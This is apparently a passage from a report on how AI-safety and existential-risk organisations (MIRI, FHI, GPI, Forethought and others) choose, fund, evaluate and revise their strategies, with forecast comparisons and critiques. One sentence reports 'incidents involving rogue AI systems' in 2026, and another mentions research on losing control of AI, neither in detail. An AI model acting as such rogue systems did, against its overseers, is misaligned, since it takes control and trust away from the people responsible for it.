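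AI Safety Camp, one of the cheaper programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated from surveys and tracking that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS in detail but had not shared the results. Funders may therefore know more than the audit shows, since it covers only what programmes have published.

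Having more researchers doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Kidd noted that people in the field still disagree about whether one of its best-known methods, training AI on human feedback, has made the world safer. But a programme can at least find out whether it changed people's careers, and ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit. Thomas-Walters also advised publishing the definition of success before anyone sees the data and having someone judge the outcomes without knowing who took part. A think tank can do both, even though it has no rejected applicants to compare with its readers. For example, an outsider could check AI companies' safety policies for a safeguard the think tank had recommended, without knowing which companies it had advised.

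### Putting dates on assumptions

A project can also fail because the world changes faster than its plan allowed for. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
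| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
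| Large effects on economic growth and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

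Todd gave two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

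Todd could correct his forecasts because he had written down numbers and dates. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. A group that had built its plan on his forecast would have known in January 2026 that it had less time than it thought, and could have replaced a three-year project with a shorter one. If the group had only written "AI will become much better at maths", it would have thought the same result was consistent with its plan.

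The last row of the table shows the risk of making every date earlier. A group that expected mass unemployment to win support for AI regulation by 2026 would have been too early, even though AI improved faster than almost anyone predicted. Todd may also have been too optimistic about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. It is safer to give each assumption its own date, since AI's abilities, its economic effects and the political response can change at different speeds.

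### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI, which plans its research by working backward from an international halt, has changed its strategy several times in 26 years. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described the changes in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into the problem, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. Its official wording changed more slowly. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

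From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clearer thinking. In 2013 it began to focus on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, and on helping the new field of AI alignment get started elsewhere. In 2017 it switched to a new set of alignment projects that needed much more engineering.

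In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI deserves credit for saying so publicly. But it judged the push by how hopeful its leaders felt, and outsiders could not easily check that judgment because MIRI kept its research private by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI.

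MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and explaining its views. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The 2024 update gives several pieces of evidence for the change:

- MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected.
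- The public and policymakers responded better than expected to arguments about extinction. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week.
- The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

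MIRI thought the policy efforts in its new plan were very unlikely to succeed, but said that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". The evidence supports the first steps of MIRI's theory of change, in which people hear the argument and take it seriously. There is much less evidence about the later steps, in which rival governments agree to a halt and enforce it.

MIRI published an internal disagreement in a footnote. Lisa Thiergart accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as research on safety standards, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She also wanted MIRI to rely less on philosophical arguments to the public. She expected to achieve more by influencing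 AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI has partly followed this advice by setting up the Technical Governance Team, which wrote the research agenda and the draft treaty. Thiergart's doubts about quick regulation have held up fairly well. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a treaty, said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

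People outside MIRI also objected. One reader thought alignment might still be solvable within ten years, because only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another reader worried that if AI companies made real or apparent progress on alignment, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. Someone replying for MIRI said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers would solve alignment in time. The strategy therefore depends largely on the assumption that researchers won't, which MIRI can monitor, though it would still have to decide what would count as progress.

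A change of strategy also has drawbacks. Readers of MIRI's update asked how confident it was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team was leaving. One reader objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so MIRI should keep supporting the research that would be needed during it. Another pointed out that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

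The update also included a forecast from autumn 2023, in which MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI reached human level across the board, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52 years. Readers can now ask whether AI has progressed faster than the forecast implied, and whether a plan that depends on slow international negotiations still has enough time.

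### MIRI's plans since 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action". The book is an output, and its effect on those politicians is an early outcome.

MIRI's staff have continued to experiment, and in June 2026 they announced *AI StopWatch*, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. They hope that people who come for this news will become more open to MIRI's views on extinction. MIRI could test this by surveying new subscribers when they join and again six months later. Surveys before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard found that the audience's views on existential risk had changed, but same-day surveys can't show whether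 a change lasts.

By the autumn, the chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, and there had been a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems. MIRI responded that the global conversation had begun, and its leaders endorsed a new policy statement by Aaron Scher. These events fit MIRI's theory of change, but the incidents and other people's warnings may have mattered more than anything MIRI did. MIRI is frank about its longer record on its website, where it writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

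MIRI's 2024 update says that MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. It doesn't say what result would show that the campaign for a halt was the wrong strategy, or by when. In a discussion with possible donors at the end of 2025, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, said the organisation wants the freedom to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of success. The employee also thought that staff's estimates of a project's chance of success are usually about right. Outsiders could check this only if MIRI recorded the estimates in advance and published them later, and even then it would take many projects. If 20 projects each had a 10% chance of success, MIRI should expect two successes, but there would still be a 12% chance of none (0.9²⁰).

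Donors have given MIRI time to try its strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that it raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it had asked for, then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Its reserves have roughly tripled, and it plans to hire more people and take on more ambitious projects. MIRI no longer has to spend much of 2026 raising money, so it is under less pressure to persuade donors that the strategy is working and will have to rely more on its own tests.

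## Dividing strategy research among organisations

MIRI answers mainly to its donors. Other groups that do strategy research have to satisfy a university faculty, a paying client or, if they work inside a funder, the colleagues who make its grants, and this affects which questions they can study.

University centres give their staff credibility and students to teach. The best-known centres still open are CSER in Cambridge and the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, which has run research fellowships for students. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, has grown from two researchers to more than 60 staff and also sponsors IAPS. Some funders have had their own researchers. Open Philanthropy's former Worldview Investigations team, for example, wrote long reports on questions such as when transformative AI might arrive.

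| Type of organisation | Whom it has to satisfy | What this favours | What this discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Faculty, journals, academic funders | Careful papers and teaching | Quick projects, and subjects that belong to no department |
| Independent group, such as Forethought or Convergence | A few donors | Unusual questions | Conclusions those donors would dislike |
| Think tank | Clients and policymakers | Usable answers to current questions | Slow work on basic concepts |
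| Funder's own team | Colleagues who make grants | Questions that affect where money goes | Questions that no grant depends on |

These are only tendencies, and a group's incentives can change with its funding. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that it began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills, such as the ethics of human enhancement for an EU project. Later, FHI studied weaknesses in insurers' risk models for the company Amlin, which supplied about a fifth of its funding up to 2016.

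Donors became more generous after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI could then choose its own questions. But it never spent a large part of the second grant, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum.

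### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI looked for important subjects that other academics didn't yet take seriously, tried to show that researchers could make progress on them, and then handed them over. In 2016 it stated on its website that a question had to be critically important and unduly neglected, and that FHI had to have some idea how to answer it. These conditions are close to importance, neglectedness and tractability. Around 2010 FHI moved away from human enhancement, although the subject still interested academics and the public, because catastrophic risks and AI seemed likely to matter more.

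At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In 2021 FHI's largest team left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports a statement from the university that it regularly considers the best structures for research and decided to close FHI after doing so. According to Bostrom, the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

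Bostrom also asked whether the closure was connected to the scandal over a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. He says the university denied any connection. He had published the email and apologised for it in January 2023. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

FHI's conflict with the faculty began before the scandal. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also wanted to move faster than the university's procedures allowed. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. During the first wave of COVID-19, an FHI researcher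 leading a forecasting project wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about a second wave. Donors offered the money, but some of it was for outside software engineers, and accepting it through the university proved too difficult.

FHI was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the first executive director of CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he wrote to Bostrom criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in those relations and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Almost all of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The head of the faculty declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with its general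 statement.

FHI's senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, moving to a college or the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford altogether. They were reluctant to give up the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

FHI had lost much of its value before it closed. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. It had also lost most of its junior researchers, including those on a programme that gave promising people two years to explore the field. Sandberg says FHI created the programme because job applicants were often too focused on narrow topics. FHI took chances on people on contracts of two or three years, and extended only about 30% of these.

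Many former FHI staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. In its closing message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, FHI said that such organisations now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". But few of these employers would pay someone to spend a year looking for a risk that nobody has thought of, because AI companies' safety teams have products to test and think tanks have clients to serve.

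### The end of the Global Priorities Institute

The same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which could still hire after FHI had to stop. Ough describes GPI as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests the faculty could tolerate research on very large questions from an institute that behaved more like an ordinary academic department.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018. According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave it £2 million and two private donors pledged another £2 million. GPI tried to get philosophers, economists and psychologists at other universities to study how to do the most good. It held 20 academic workshops, published papers in leading journals and trained young economists, who went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT.

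The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. The notice on its website lists its achievements but gives no reason for the closure. Money had become less plentiful in the institute's last years, but that may not be why it closed. The case shows that academic respectability was not enough to keep such a centre open.

GPI's leaders had already expected most of its influence to come through researchers elsewhere, since professors rarely move to a new institute. Those researchers can carry on, and GPI has left its research agendas online for them, but they have lost the people who organised the workshops and brought the disciplines together. They have also lost an institute that funded work on both sides of the argument over longtermism and existential risk. GPI published the best-known defence of strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many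 of today's decisions, as well as several papers by David Thorstad that criticise the case for giving existential risk priority.

### How Forethought was set up

Forethought started in mid-2024, a few months after FHI closed. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it after a series of seminars on ideas they had been collecting in shared documents. When they announced it, they named FHI and the Worldview Investigations team, where Davidson had worked, as inspirations whose focus on large questions and high intellectual standards they wanted to share.

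Unlike FHI, Forethought belongs to no university. It therefore doesn't depend on a faculty, and it can hire whom it likes and publish on its own website. At its launch, however, all its money came from two wealthy donors and would last only until about March 2026. Forethought said that it wanted more donors partly to reduce its dependence on these two.

The founders planned to keep the organisation small and recruit from the few people with the best records on hard questions about AI. They would write mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and governments, and leave direct work with policymakers to others. Senior researchers would choose their own subjects and publish freely, even if colleagues disagreed.

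By late 2025 Forethought had nine staff, six of them researchers. While the organisation was recruiting more, its staff described how it works. The team meets weekly and holds regular seminars. Researchers comment on each other's drafts, and most get detailed weekly feedback from the same manager on what went well and what could improve. Staff also give one another feedback at each retreat. Junior research fellows mostly help with senior colleagues' projects at first, but spend 20–50% of their time exploring their own ideas.

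Forethought keeps a list of questions that staff broadly agree someone there should answer, but researchers are free to work on others. One researcher said nobody had imposed a project on her, but that she still felt drawn towards projects her colleagues would approve of, and sometimes had to resist this. Staff disagree about how to choose projects. Some think constantly asking which project will have the most impact kills curiosity. Others worry more that researchers could easily fill their time with interesting work that will never matter.

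Several people thought the Forethought team's views were too similar, and one worried that it was "a bit of an echo chamber". A sympathetic outsider answered that a team needs some shared assumptions. If Forethought hired people who expected AI to be a normal technology, the outsider argued, the team might spend all its time arguing about the basics, so it would be better to invite such people for a week. Yet one person involved in hiring had shortlisted someone who doesn't believe AI will cause explosive growth.

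Extra research groups are much less useful if they all think alike. Suppose four groups review a plan and each has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, but it could be as low as 30% if all four share the assumption that hides the flaw. A funder might therefore get more from adding a second group with an unusual outlook than from doubling the size of the first, even if the second group is somewhat less skilled.

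### Maps of who believes what

Groups that disagree can still avoid hindering each other if they know each other's aims. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas began the Strategic Perspectives project to help people in AI governance do this. He described 14 approaches and added a fifteenth category for any he had missed. For example, "Partisan" means choosing a developer or country to support in the race to build advanced AI, "Coalitional" means creating a joint programme to prevent a race, and "Containing" means delaying the technology or preventing it from being built. "Network-building" means training talented people to advise decision-makers later, as Muehlhauser recommended.

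For each approach, Maas wanted to set out its assumptions, its theory of victory, the historical cases its supporters rely on, and the actions it recommends. The IAPS comparison of nine visions does something similar, but it starts from possible routes to safety and rates them, whereas Maas started from the views that people in the field already held.

He also distinguished strategic clarity from the goals of *strategic consensus*, which means that nearly everyone shares the same plan, and *strategic coherence*, which requires only that different groups' efforts don't seriously damage each other. Coherence is easier to achieve and may be enough. For example, one group could work on safety standards for AI companies while another prepares for a moratorium, as long as the first doesn't tell governments that the standards make a moratorium unnecessary.

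One reader agreed with ten of the approaches and saw little reason to choose between them, arguing that people should pursue every good opportunity. Maas accepted that people could combine several and said he favoured a mixture himself, but he would change it if the situation changed. If advanced AI were very close and alignment looked feasible, he would favour new regulation designed for it and technical preparation for the first such system. If alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containment. Someone who supports ten approaches still has to decide where to assign the next researcher, and some approaches conflict, such as helping one country win a race and trying to stop the race.

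Another reader suggested adding the evidence that should make people more or less confident in each approach. This would have made the map much more useful by showing supporters of containment, for instance, which technical results should change their minds. But Maas published only an introduction and a second instalment, so the project never reached a detailed comparison of the approaches.

The second instalment sorted existing research into four kinds of work: understanding the problem, listing possible solutions, building a theory of victory, and comparing theories. Maas later wrote a long literature review of the field that similarly separates research on problems, options and proposals. Newcomers can use such a review to find earlier work and avoid repeating it, and groups can use it to see which subjects have few papers. But groups can't tell from the number of papers whether a subject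 is neglected or whether researchers looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

A map can also show that two groups disagree because one expects alignment to be easy and the other doesn't, though not which of them is right.

### Agendas that many groups agree on

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt to record broad agreement on what to research. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics, AI developers and government officials. The text started from existing agendas from the International AI Safety Report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, then went through several revisions based on participants' written and in-person comments.

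The Singapore Conference on AI, which hosted the meeting, wanted to identify technical research that people broadly agreed was valuable. The resulting document sorts this research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, called it a "living document" and continued to invite comments.

A second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the Shanghai AI Lab, and researchers from IAPS and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The new edition puts more emphasis on how society can withstand harm from AI. Its contents list, published by Singapore AISI, includes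 a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. A companion report covers autonomous AI agents.

That section shows what agreement can achieve. An official who wants to fund research on loss of control can point out that specialists from rival countries consider it a legitimate subject. A young researcher can choose it without seeming eccentric. Researchers in China and Britain may also find it easier to work together on a problem that people from both countries put on the same list.

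But people who agree that research is valuable can still disagree about strategy. A supporter of MIRI's Halt and someone who wants the United States to win the race could both support better tests for loss of control. The first would use the results to argue for stopping, and the second to help the United States build a safer system first. Because the Consensus covers technical research, it doesn't settle which strategy is right. It also gives no guidance on whether the next $10 million should go to those tests or to something else on the list. The IAPS survey was an attempt to provide that guidance.

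The method favours familiar subjects too. The first edition drew on existing agendas, so a risk missing from all of them could enter only if a participant raised it and others agreed. FHI worked on AI risk when most academics would have laughed at it, and a similar process held in 2005 would probably have left it out. Groups such as Forethought are therefore still useful after a consensus, because they can look for what it missed.

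Another reason agreement is weaker evidence than it looks is that readers of an agreed text can't tell whether a sentence has enthusiastic support or is merely one that nobody fought to remove. In a survey, by contrast, they can see how many respondents rated a subject highly and how much the ratings varied, as long as the ratings are public.

### Publishing a strategy or keeping it private

All these ways of coordinating work better if groups explain their plans publicly, which also lets readers find mistakes. Toby Ord, for example, could challenge Forethought's essay on postponing questions because its reasoning was public. While recruiting, Forethought also let its staff criticise it in public, which helped applicants decide whether they would fit in.

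Publication can also do harm. FHI's researchers helped develop the idea of an information hazard and described a related problem, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten groups have each discovered the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The decision then depends on the most optimistic group, even though each group is usually right.

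A group can reduce this risk by asking the others before it publishes and accepting the majority's view. Giving every group a veto would keep too much harmless work from being published. If each of the ten groups had a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless paper for a dangerous one, together they would block about 65% of harmless papers.

Much of what groups keep private would be politically awkward to publish, but not dangerous. Cotton-Barratt shared his resignation letter with FHI's staff and some of its allies to help the institute improve. The letter reached the philosophy faculty without his involvement, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". A think tank could have similar trouble if it published a frank assessment of the officials it was trying to persuade.

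Researchers can also have a reason to delay stating their preferences. Maas at first held back his among the 14 approaches because he didn't want to influence readers before he had described them all.

A group can often separate the parts of a strategy that need secrecy from the rest. It could publish its objective, its main assumptions and the results that would make it change the strategy, but withhold the names of its contacts and details that would help an attacker. It could show the private part to a few critics who don't depend on it for money or jobs. If a group keeps everything private, as MIRI did by default with its technical research, donors and colleagues have to trust its judgement.

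### The criticism in *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had worked at FHI and CSER respectively, argued in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unrepresentative community had too much influence over how people study existential risk. The paper first appeared in 2021 and has since become a book chapter.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines three views: that people should use technology to transform human nature, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, and that the far future matters far more than the present. They accepted that people may hold these views, but objected to building them into the study of risks that threaten everyone.

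This can happen with the definition of existential risk. If an existential catastrophe includes the loss of humanity's potential, someone has to decide what that potential is. Bostrom has counted a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a peaceful society that lived well for a million years but chose to stop developing new technology would have suffered one. Many people would consider that society a success and might not want to pay for research that treats its outcome like extinction.

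Cremer and Kemp also argued that existential-risk researchers concentrate too much on individual hazards, such as a new virus or AI system, and too little on weaknesses that could turn several smaller shocks into a catastrophe. Specialists in natural disasters, by contrast, study the hazard, how many people it would reach and how well those people could cope. A group that ranks hazards separately might therefore overlook a fragile food supply, which would not cause a catastrophe alone but would make many others worse.

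They thought the approach could also justify dangerous policies. If preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice, then worldwide surveillance or emergency powers may seem reasonable. Bostrom has discussed such surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies.

Cremer and Kemp also worried about funding. Their colleagues had disagreed about whether they should publish the paper, partly because funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This concern shows how a few funders can discourage criticism without asking anyone to keep quiet. Cremer and Kemp wanted more varied researchers and funders, and more democratic control over policies. They also wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of which futures are best.

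Some readers replied that few researchers hold all three views, and that one can worry about existential risk without holding any of them. The best support for the second point is a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley in the Global Priorities Institute's collection *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to people alive today, already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They want governments to follow that analysis because voters could accept it, whereas policy based on the far future would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

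This answers the criticism that concern about extinction depends on unusual values, but not the criticism about priorities, because values still affect which risks a group studies and how much it would give up to reduce them. For instance, Forethought's work on reaching a near-best future depends much more on views about what a good future contains than work on preventing pandemics does.

Facts are hard to separate from ethics, because someone has to decide which catastrophes are bad enough to study before anyone can study how they happen. Democratic control also leaves out people who will live in later centuries, since they can't vote. But researchers can at least state their ethical assumptions separately, so that readers who reject them can still use the facts.

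Since 2021 more people have joined the discussion. The two Singapore meetings included officials and researchers from several Asian countries, and hundreds of experts took part in the 2025 Delphi study. The field is now less narrow, but most of the people added are specialists. A citizens' assembly on whether to build superintelligence would come closer to what Cremer and Kemp had in mind.

There has been less progress on funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried seemed about to become a second very large donor, but his business collapsed that autumn and turned out to be a fraud. MIRI's biggest recent gift came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has also supplied much of Coefficient Giving's money. The closure of FHI and GPI removed two places where researchers had a university employer as well as donors, though both relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. A researcher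 who wants to criticise the largest funders now has fewer places to do it from. Those funders could help by giving some long-term money to an independent body that would choose which critics to support without telling the funders in advance.
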